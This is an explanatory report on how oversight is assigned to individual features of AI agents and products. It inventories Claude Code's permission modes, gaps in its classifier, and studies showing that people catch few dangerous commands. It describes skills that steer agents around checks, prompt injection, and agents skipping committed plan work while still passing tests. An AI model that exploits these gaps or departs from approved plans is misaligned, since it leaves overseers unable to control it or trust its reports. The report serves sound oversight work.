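# Unsupervised features in AI products that otherwise require human oversight

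## Products in which only some features need a human

Many AI products that act on files, accounts or machines rely on a person who either approves actions beforehand or watches the software and can step in. Some of these products also have a feature that acts without that person. How much oversight such a feature needs, and what kind, is a practical question for anyone who builds, buys or regulates the product. Three products already in use show the forms this question takes.

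Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, includes a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs terminal commands and calls outside tools. By default, common commands that only read information run immediately, while riskier ones, such as commands that delete files, need the user's confirmation. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* also describes a setting called Allow all, which lets every tool call run without confirmation.

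ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, can run scheduled tasks. The user writes an instruction once, and ChatGPT carries it out at a set time or when something happens in a connected account, such as an email arriving. One example in OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* is an hourly search of the user's mail for news of a package. The search may run while the user is asleep. ChatGPT may still need the user's consent to send a message or change outside data, in which case the task pauses until the user has reviewed the action.

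Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a package that steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary roads while a driver keeps watch. The package also includes Summon, which drives the empty car through a car park to its owner. The owner stands nearby and holds down a button in a phone app, and the car stops when the owner lets go.

### Sorting features by what a human must do

A *feature* is one distinct capability of a product, with its own trigger, powers and operating conditions. A scheduled task, for example, is triggered by a clock or an incoming message and can do whatever the connected accounts allow. *Operating conditions* are the places, speeds, data or systems in which the maker intends the feature to work, such as private car parks for Summon.

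An *oversight requirement* is a rule about what a human must do before, during or after a feature acts. Under *prior approval*, a human must say yes before the action runs. Under *live supervision*, a human watches while the feature acts and can stop it. Under *later review*, a human checks the result or the record afterward. An *unsupervised feature* acts without live supervision or prior approval of its individual actions, though someone may review its results later.

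The words "individual actions" matter in that definition. A user agrees to create every scheduled task, but approves only the task as a whole, not the particular emails it later opens. If this general agreement counted as prior approval, hardly any feature would be unsupervised, since somebody switches on every product at some point.

| Feature | What the human must do | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
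| Visual Studio Code agent, default setting | Confirm each action that no rule has already cleared | Prior approval |
| Visual Studio Code agent, Allow all | Nothing before or during the work | Unsupervised |
| ChatGPT scheduled task, reading and summarising | Nothing before or during the run; results are there to read | Unsupervised, with later review |
| ChatGPT scheduled task, at an action that needs consent | Approve the action before it goes ahead | Prior approval |
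| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Watch the road from the driver's seat and take over when needed | Live supervision |
| Tesla Summon | Watch the car from outside and release the button to stop it | Live supervision |

The scheduled task has two rows because a single run can move from one kind of oversight to another. The coding agent's default setting is similar, since it runs read-only commands without asking for approval. Summon may be the surprising entry in the table, because it is not an unsupervised feature even though it is the only entry in which a machine moves with nobody aboard.

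### Why oversight attaches to the feature

Visual Studio Code's agent needs human approval for its actions under the default setting, but not under Allow all. The editor can also run an agent session in a separate working copy of the code, and Microsoft always gives those sessions Allow all, so a company considering the product can't tell from the default setting alone whether a human will approve what the agent does.

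Answers about whole products also go out of date. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user by default before every file write and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where a classifier, a model that decides which proposed actions to allow and which to block, reviews actions in the user's place. Both modes existed before and after the change, so a description of the oversight in each mode would have needed a correction only to the line naming the starting mode, while a description that said only "Claude Code asks first" would have needed to be rewritten.

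The main reason to set oversight by feature is that risk depends on what each feature can do and the conditions in which it runs. A task that reads a calendar and writes a summary can do less damage than one that can delete files, even if both run overnight in the same product. A single oversight rule for the whole product will be too strict for the first task or too lax for the second.

Assessing each feature separately would miss how the features affect one another. Features of one product share code and settings, and often a user, whose attention is limited and whose habits carry over from one feature to another. This is a reason to check for interactions after setting requirements for each feature, but it does not justify a single rule for the whole product.

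### The rule in driving automation

Car engineers have worked feature by feature for more than a decade. SAE International, a standards body, maintains a document known as J3016 that sorts driving automation into six levels. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), and its short descriptions of the levels come to this:

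- **Level 0:** no driving automation.
- **Level 1:** support for steering or speed, under continual supervision by the driver.
- **Level 2:** support for both steering and speed, still under continual supervision by the driver.
- **Level 3:** automated driving under defined conditions, with a human who must drive after an alert or an evident malfunction.
- **Level 4:** automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a human to drive in order to reduce risk.
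- **Level 5:** automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive.

SAE International defines the levels by who performs which part of the "dynamic driving task", and cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions. An early summary, SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), explains that this task covers steering, braking, accelerating, monitoring the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination. The summary divides the work by who steers and controls the speed, who monitors the surroundings, and who takes over when the system cannot go on. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, while the human monitors and takes over. At Level 3 the system also monitors, so the human only has to take over. At Level 4 the system does all three.

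Live supervision ends between Level 2 and Level 3, and the duty to stand by ends between Level 3 and Level 4. A scheduled task that pauses for consent is a little like Level 3 in that nobody watches it but a person may have to step in. The likeness is limited because, unlike a car in traffic, a paused task can wait until morning.

A single vehicle may have several features at different levels, and its level at any moment is that of the feature engaged. The 2014 summary already included this rule, and the 2026 edition keeps it. The term "a Level 4 car" is therefore imprecise, since the same car might run at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 4 in a garage equipped for automated valet parking, where the car parks itself and no one has to watch.

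A level also does not measure a feature's quality. In 2014 SAE International called the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", and the current text states that the document is not a safety standard. Level 2 means that the design relies on a supervising driver. It does not establish whether that reliance is wise for a particular feature on particular roads, or what the law requires.

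### Assigned supervision and actual supervision

SAE International defines a person's "role" as the part that the system's design expects that person to play, which may differ from what the person does. In the standard's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, states this as a test that any owner can apply: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

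There are good reasons to define a level this way. If the level rose each time a driver glanced at a phone, nobody could state it in a manual, and a careless driver could escape the duty to supervise by ignoring it. But a level defined this way does not show how well anyone supervises.

Users can fail to supervise a feature because the product does not give them what they need to do so, not only because they are careless. *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes two crashes in snowy car parks. Snow was blocking the forward cameras, the phone app showed the blocked view, and neither user stopped the car. In other incidents, the app gave users an incomplete view of the car's surroundings, which made it hard for them to tell that an impact was coming.

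Prior approval has the same weakness. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts of a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers were not working on their own projects, so people may be more careful in daily use, and Anthropic was arguing for automated review. Even so, the refusal rate is too low to assume that an approval prompt amounts to a check. An assessment of any feature needs to establish how people actually carry out the role it assigns them, as well as what that role is.

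### Interventions that leave the human's job alone

J3016 excludes some functions that act without human approval. The best-known example is automatic emergency braking, which brakes without asking the driver, usually because the driver has not reacted. SAE International excludes it because it intervenes only momentarily and does not perform any of the driving on a sustained basis. The driver has the same job before, during and after the intervention. The *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, an industry study, similarly counts a function as driving automation if it keeps control of the vehicle's motion "between and across events", but not if it only responds to a particular event such as an imminent collision.

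The same reasoning applies to software, with some care. A filter that stops a developer from publishing a password leaves the developer's work unchanged and needs testing more than supervision. An agent's deletion of a database also takes only a moment, but the agent was doing work that the developer had stopped doing. The distinction depends on whether the function takes over part of a person's task, and how long it acts is only a rough sign of that. A car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, so the exclusion doesn't mean that emergency braking is harmless.

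### Four functions that can be automated separately

Dividing a system into functions before deciding how far to automate it is a practice older than J3016. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and to what extent. The four functions are gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

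In its default setting, the coding agent in Visual Studio Code reads the files, works out what is wrong and picks a command, and the user decides only whether to let a risky command run. The auto-execution mode, Allow all, automates that decision and leaves the other steps unchanged. A scheduled task that summarises the day's messages automates gathering and analysis but leaves all the deciding and acting to the reader. People call both "autonomous", although they differ in whether a person still decides and acts, which is the difference that matters most for oversight.

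Some functions before the last one also need a check. The editor has one approval for running a tool and another for letting the tool's result into the agent's working context. Microsoft separates them because a result from outside may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to steer the agent, so gathering information can be dangerous even before the agent has decided anything.

The 2000 paper also notes in its abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Adding a human check may therefore not be enough, because approving commands is a different job from writing them, and a developer may be worse at it.

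### Driverless in appearance

People often confuse features that need no supervisor with features that only appear to have none. Level 4 automated valet parking needs no supervisor within its operating conditions. Tesla's Summon looks much the same to a passer-by, since the car moves slowly with an empty driver's seat, but Tesla classes it as Level 2. The owner's manual page, *Summon*, calls it "a supervised feature" and makes the driver, who is standing outside the car, responsible for staying in control at all times.

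Advertising can add to the confusion. When Tesla released an earlier version in 2019, it recommended the feature to people who were "dealing with a fussy child", but its release notes told users to monitor the car at all times. Axios' *Tesla's mixed messages on "Smart Summon" confuse the public* (2019) pointed out this contradiction. A parent dealing with a fussy child is responsible for supervising the car but probably doesn't supervise it well.

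The opposite error is to assume that a person who is present is supervising. SAE International's public chart of the levels, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), states that people using Level 3 to Level 5 features are not driving, even when they sit in the driver's seat. Likewise, a developer may be at the keyboard while an agent works under Allow all, but the design doesn't require it, and the agent would continue if the developer left.

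A useful first test is to take the person away and see whether the feature keeps running. Summon stops when the user releases the button or the phone loses its connection, while a Level 4 parking feature and an agent under "Allow all" continue. The test identifies features that need nobody present, but it cannot show whether a person who is present is paying attention, since a user can hold the Summon button while looking elsewhere.

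### The order of work

Setting oversight requirements for a product of this kind starts with listing its features, because a feature missing from the list gets no requirement. The next step is to learn what human checks achieve in practice, since requiring prior approval does little good where approvers accept nearly everything. The third is to check the law, which may set a minimum for a particular feature regardless of what its maker would prefer. It makes sense to choose the oversight for each feature only after these steps, based on the harm the feature could do and the checks that would work. These choices then need to be tested together, because the same person may have to supervise several features and may carry habits from one to the next. Finally, an audit compares the oversight on paper with what people and software did.

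## Listing the features and how each is supervised in practice

A vendor's list of features is a good place to start an inventory, but one listed feature is often supervised in several ways, and the list leaves out anything users have set up themselves. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes autonomy as a setting of the software around the model, "adjustable per task, per tool, and per organizational policy". An inventory therefore also has to draw on the settings in use on people's machines.

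### What to record

An inventory needs the answers to seven questions about each feature:

1. What starts it? It may be a user's request, a clock, an incoming message or another agent.
2. What can it change? The entry should give the most that the feature could do, since typical use says little about the worst case.
3. Whose credentials does it use? An agent working through an employee's account can reach whatever that account can reach, and the logs will show the employee's name.
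4. What are its operating conditions, such as folders, websites or hours?
5. Who oversees it, and is that by prior approval, live supervision or later review?
6. What happens if that person does not respond?
7. Who can alter any of these settings?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, also recorded whether one approval covers all later actions of the same kind and whether the user can withdraw the approval. Both details belong under the fifth question.

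A feature that displays a prompt but goes ahead when nobody answers does not have prior approval. Claude Code either waits or refuses when nobody answers. An ordinary prompt in the terminal stays open. In the mode where a classifier replaces most prompts, a prompt about deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home folder, counts down for two minutes, and then Claude Code denies the command. When Claude Code runs without an interactive session, it denies any action that still needs approval.

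An organisation can give the classifier in Claude Code extra restrictions, but Anthropic warns that a developer's personal exception can override some of them. The only restriction that developers cannot override is a deny rule in the settings that administrators control. The classifier ignores rules stored in a project's own folder, because otherwise the project's author could grant the agent exceptions on other people's machines.

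The vendor's documentation will answer many of these questions. The next step is to compare those answers with the settings in use. This is fairly easy in Claude Code, where one screen lists every permission rule and the file it comes from. If the documentation does not explain what a feature does when no one answers its prompts, the assessor can find out by starting it in a test account and leaving the prompts unanswered.

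### Where one feature ends and another begins

Two capabilities need separate entries if they differ in what starts them, what they can change, or what a human has to do. Otherwise one entry is enough, even if the vendor gives them different names.

"Scheduled tasks" in Claude Code, for example, is too coarse an entry because it covers tasks that are supervised differently. Two kinds run in their own sessions. A local task runs on the user's computer, only while the app is open and the machine is awake. The user picks its *permission mode*, which determines which actions need prior approval, and Anthropic notes that a run stalls if nobody answers a prompt. A cloud task can run with the laptop closed. A clock, a request from another program or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub can start it. The user does not choose a permission mode, and the run normally starts in auto mode, where the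 classifier replaces most prompts. The task also has access to every outside service the user has connected, unless the user removes some, and Anthropic says this includes write access.

Cloud scheduled tasks run without stopping for approval, and they can run overnight while the laptop is closed. Local ones stop for approval and cannot run on a closed laptop, so an assessor who tested only those might misreport how the cloud kind works. An assessor could make a similar mistake with HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. Its actions require approval by default, but Staufer and colleagues found that agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it.

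An inventory can also divide features too finely. Suppose an assessor makes one entry for Claude Code's web-fetching tool and another for each command that downloads something. The fetching tool might look well contained because its entry shows a short list of approved websites. But Anthropic cautions that limiting this tool does not limit network access if the agent can also run shell commands. A reviewer could approve each entry without noticing that the tool and the commands give the agent the same access. A single entry for network access would show both routes to the same person.

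In borderline cases, it helps to list two capabilities separately if they could ever need different oversight. By this test, reading files inside the project folder is a separate feature from reading the rest of the disk, but reading one source file and reading another are the same feature.

### An inventory of one coding agent

The tables below apply the seven questions to Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in late 2026. The first covers what each feature can do.

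| Feature | What starts it | What it can change | Credentials | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | The agent, while working on a request | Nothing on disk, but the contents enter the agent's working context | The user's account on the computer | Project folder; elsewhere, usually after a prompt |
| Editing project files | The agent, while working on a request | Files in the project | The user's account on the computer | Project folder, with special rules for settings and version-control files |
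| Running commands | The agent, while working on a request | Potentially anything the user's account can change | The user's account, plus logins and keys available to commands | The computer, or an isolated part of it if someone sets that up |
| Reaching the network | The agent, while working on a request | Data held by outside services; it can also send data out | The user's logins and keys for those services | Sites that the rules, the user or the classifier allow |
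| Delegating to subagents (helper agents for side tasks) | The agent, when a task fits a subagent's description | Whatever the subagent's tools allow | Same as the main agent | Within the session, in the background by default |
| Cloud scheduled task | A clock, another program, a GitHub event or the user | Selected code repositories and connected services | The user's GitHub identity and linked accounts | Usually Anthropic's servers, with a limited list of websites by default |
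| Local scheduled task | A clock or the user | Local files and anything local tools can reach | The user's account on the computer | App open and computer awake |

The second table covers oversight, with a column for each of two permission modes because the human's role differs between them. In Manual mode, the user approves most actions that change something. In auto mode, the usual starting mode, the classifier handles much of that approval.

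| Feature | Manual mode | Auto mode | If nobody responds | Who can alter the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | No approval inside the project folder | Same; the first read elsewhere normally brings a prompt | The prompt waits | User, administrator |
| Editing project files | Prior approval, for one edit or for the session | Neither a human nor the classifier checks ordinary edits | Manual: the prompt waits. Auto: there is no prompt | User, administrator, authors of shared project settings |
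| Running commands | Prior approval, except for read-only commands and those that a saved rule allows | Classifier, with similar exceptions | Manual: the prompt waits. Auto: repeated blocks bring prompts back | User, administrator, authors of shared project settings |
| Reaching the network | Prior approval, unless a saved rule allows it | Classifier, which allows read-only requests by default | Same as for commands | User, administrator, authors of shared project settings |
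| Delegating to subagents | The session's rules, unless a custom subagent sets its own mode | Classifier checks the task, the actions and the final report | The subagent has no tool for asking the user a question | User, project authors, plug-in authors, administrator |
| Cloud scheduled task | Not offered as a choice | Classifier, with a record for later review | The run waits until someone opens it and answers | The task's owner; organisation owners can switch the feature off |
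| Local scheduled task | Prior approval, if the task uses this mode | Classifier, if the task uses this mode | The run stalls | User, administrator |

In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions, but Anthropic lets ordinary file edits inside the project folder skip it. The inventory entry is easy to get wrong because a buyer who hears about the classifier may assume that it reviews every action. People check these edits only afterward, for example when a developer compares the old and new versions. That may be adequate for a project with good version control, and the inventory should record that the arrangement depends on it.

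Subagents are listed separately because an agent starts them, not a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever operates the software coordinating a group of agents keep oversight coherent across the whole chain. In auto mode, Claude Code does this by applying the same rules to a subagent's actions as to the main agent's, and by ignoring any permission mode in the subagent's definition. A classifier also checks the subagent's final report, but if it flags the work, the main agent still receives the report, with a warning at the top.

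### What other developers disclose

Claude Code is unusually easy to inventory. Staufer and colleagues looked for public information about 30 agents on eight safety topics, including evaluations, outside testing and known incidents. Claude Code was the only agent for which they found information on all eight. Across all the agents, 135 of the 240 entries were empty.

Developers published more about their controls, though still unevenly. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none despite running autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Ten gave users a detailed record of actions and the model's visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. Five offered a mode for watching critical actions live.

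The survey assesses each product as a whole, so these numbers don't show how many developers disclose autonomy and oversight for each feature. Claude Code, for instance, gets a single range on a five-step autonomy scale. The low end is its planning mode, which is close to a simple chatbot, and the high end is its automatic mode, which takes many steps without approval. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that ordinary chat and a "deep research" function in the same product can be far apart on the scale. A buyer can use the survey to find out whether a product has a stop button, but would have to ask the vendor which features it stops.

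The survey also describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025, using public material and no experimental tests. An empty entry can mean that a control exists but is undocumented. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

### Features that users create

Users create some unsupervised features themselves, so even complete documentation would miss them. They usually do this with an *allow rule*, a saved setting that lets a given kind of action run without further approval. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user can write a rule by hand or choose "don't ask again" at a prompt. For a shell command, that choice normally applies to every future session in the same code repository. A rule can cover one exact command or a family of commands. Teams can share rules along with their code, so a developer may be working under an exception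 that a colleague made.

In June 2026, Anthropic published figures on how common this was. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, because they allow programs that can run arbitrary code. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of users who had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the command line was 48% in the first case and about 24% in the second.

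A quarter of interactive sessions also started in the mode that skips permission prompts and most safety checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures do not measure how many commands ran unreviewed, and the first counts sessions rather than users, so heavy users weigh more in it. Both figures also predate the August change of default, and auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules. Still, a company that relied only on the manual in June and wrote "prior approval" beside "running commands" would have been wrong about many of its developers if they resembled these users.

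Sometimes the vendor encourages the user to create the exception. Anthropic suggests running a new local scheduled task once and selecting "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs skip most of those prompts and don't stall. This is sensible for a harmless task, and the user can review and revoke the approvals on the task's page. But the inventory has to record the saved approvals as well as the task's permission mode, or it will list a check that no longer happens.

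Users also loosen oversight by importing some *skills*, which are reusable instruction files that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million skills from public code repositories. About one in seventeen, or some 88,000, contained a line that reduced human control, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking. Around 70% of such lines applied in all circumstances. The totals are estimates from an automated detector. In a test sample, it missed 39% of these lines, and 30% of the lines it flagged were false positives. In the sample the researchers labelled by hand, lines that tightened oversight were more than twice as common as lines that loosened it.

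Claude Code enforces its permission rules whatever the agent's instructions are, so a sentence in a skill cannot switch off a Manual-mode prompt the way an allow rule can. A skill can remove a check that existed only as an instruction, such as a request to ask before publishing, and Sanko and Tian note that it can sometimes steer an agent around an enforced check too. Loosening lines spread mostly through copying, and 2.4% of the families of near-identical skills that contain them account for half of all copies. An organisation short of time could therefore start with the skills its staff have copied most widely, and add an entry to the inventory wherever one changes what a human has to do.

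## How much human approval catches

An inventory entry that reads "prior approval" shows that someone has to answer a prompt, but not the *catch rate*, which is the share of dangerous actions that person stops. A prompt with a very low catch rate is hardly worth requiring. Anthropic measured the rate for Claude Code in the study of 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier and published the results in August 2026.

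### The experiment

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

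Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. With a sample this large, the margin of error on the human figure is only about two percentage points, so the doubts about it concern the study's design.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through prompts faster from the start.

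Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in this experiment. This matters because a tester who refused every command would have had a perfect catch rate but completed no work.

### What approval adds to a classifier

A company might hope to catch more by requiring both checks. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

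| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the two checks would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone caught 89.0%, so human approval added 0.6 percentage points. This required testers to answer prompts throughout 1,053 sessions.

The gain is smaller than the two catch rates would suggest. If the checks had failed independently, testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16. They caught 6, or 5.2%. The commands that got past the classifier also tended to get past people. Anthropic did not say how many different commands it used. If a few obscure ones account for most of the 116, the overlap might differ with another set.

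Even with independent errors, human approval would have added only 1.5 points, because its catch rate was just 13.6%. A more attentive reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would have raised the combined rate to 94.5%. A company that already has a classifier therefore needs to know how many of the classifier's misses its reviewers would catch, which their overall catch rate does not show.

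### Approval rates in daily use

Anthropic's usage data show that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) put the figure at 93%. Careful users could also have rates this high, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve prompts by reflex. Testing this requires knowing how many prompts should have been refused, which is why the experiment with planted commands is more informative.

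Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read many of these plans and have opinions about them. But a user can reject a safe plan because it leaves out a feature or takes an awkward approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans. The rejection rate may also differ in other systems. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, cite a deployment of another coding system in which engineers approved 82% of the plans.

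Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

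An advantage of this comparison is that it covers people's own work, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions were flagged in each mode. As an invented example, suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The published percentages would then mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

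Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskier work. A human may not have approved every harmful action in the manual sessions, since many users had allow rules.

### Whether the 13.6% applies elsewhere

Developers protecting their own work may be more careful than the testers were. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and had no real deadline, both of which ought to have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

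Other measurements suggest that people can do much better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked people to check a coding agent's finished work, some of which contained hidden defects. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and payments. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a game in which players judge commands.

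| Study | Who reviewed | What they had to catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command among ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with at least basic Python | Code defects that passed the automatic checks | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 7 actions beyond the assigned task, out of 18 | 59.6% |
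| scalex.dev | Game players, over 40,000 plays | Threats among an agent's commands | About 67% |

The tasks are too different for a ranking. People who play a game about dangerous commands presumably expect to see some, and Dissanayake and colleagues studied the review of finished code, where the reviewer can run tests. In Yan's experiment, the catch rate depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of those who allowed the call may have noticed it and not minded.

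The higher figures do show that people can do better than 13.6%. That figure comes from people who were routinely approving an agent's commands and did not know that the study was about their approvals. Many developers probably work in much the same way, but the figure is a poor estimate for a specialist who has set aside an hour to examine a database migration.

Anthropic makes this distinction too. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, handing the job to the classifier is "arguably a regression". In August, when it reported the 13.6%, it still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A company that followed this advice by turning ordinary prompts back on for production work would get the habitual approval that the experiment measured, so the advice only makes sense if the reviewer works differently from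 the testers.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Developers of coding agents use the term *approval fatigue* for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic gives this as its reason for letting software review an agent's actions, as do Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-tool company Cursor. Both companies were launching an alternative to the prompts they criticised, so independent evidence is valuable.

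Research on older kinds of automation supports the same conclusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is happening, so the operator is least prepared to step in when needed. People also tend to monitor a machine less when it usually gets things right, which is known as *automation complacency*. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a well-known review that attributes complacency to a shift in attention, with people looking less at whatever the automation is handling.

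If this applies to coding agents, adding a classifier could make human reviewers worse, because they would know that something else had already checked the command. The overlap calculation above does not allow for this, since it combines the classifier's decisions with those of testers who reviewed without its help.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that people's alertness wears off after they see an agent's code fail. In some tasks the code failed a visible check, and in others it contained a defect that no check revealed. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people, and across all the tasks participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. It also doesn't measure how fast alertness fades.

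Reviewers do not seem to notice the decline. For 79% of the missed defects with a confidence rating, the participant had rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Yan also found that people felt in control under all three permission systems, including the one that blocked the fewest unwanted actions. Surveying staff on whether they feel in control of an agent would therefore reveal little about what they catch.

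Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help much either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits, so the causes of these differences can't be determined from it.

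Replacing approval with live supervision is unlikely to solve the problem. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents at work. They focused on planning beforehand and reviewing the results afterward. Most worked for one large technology company, but their behaviour resembles that of the Summon users who did not stop their cars.

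### When approval works

Reducing the number of prompts is the usual remedy, and the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports it. But even 17% is low, so fewer prompts alone would not have made those testers a reliable check. Yan's results also suggest that reducing prompts is not enough. One group reviewed all 18 actions individually, while a second group saw only the 10 that a model had selected, including all 7 unwanted ones. The second group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for the first. A session of 18 prompts may be too short for fatigue to matter much, and screening might help more over a working day.

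Yan also tested standing rules, in which people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for categories such as spending or deleting. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were prompted about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Protection dropped even though prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a moment when the person may be inclined to agree.

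The remaining approval prompts should appear where a refusal would matter. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of the developers they surveyed wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when its instructions were ambiguous. A prompt before every shell command does not single out these cases.

Approving a whole plan is more promising than approving each step, because the reviewer can see what the steps are for. But reviewers don't always read the plan carefully. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues skimmed plans, limited their time on them or passed them through. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

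The same researchers then gave 16 developers both the ordinary plans that Claude Code and Codex produce and structured plans that mark the agent's assumptions and allow comments on each part. Developers made 67 interventions on the structured plans and 32 on the ordinary ones. The agents then carried out the accepted plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to the structured plans, but only 11 of the 18 added to the ordinary ones. One implementation of an ordinary plan passed every test of the required behaviour even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile work.

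Approving a plan therefore counts as approving an action in advance only if the plan names that action and something prevents the agent from departing from the plan. Otherwise, the developer has approved a prediction of what the agent will do, and someone needs to compare it with what the agent did.

Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Even an expert may not be able to judge an action from its command, because a short command can start a script whose contents the prompt does not show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompting, and in 31, the prompt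 gave the user too little information. Some reports were in both groups.

Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers partly because they saw plain descriptions that named the data, recipient or amount involved. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line changes to files) less often approved destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff does give a reviewer something specific to check.

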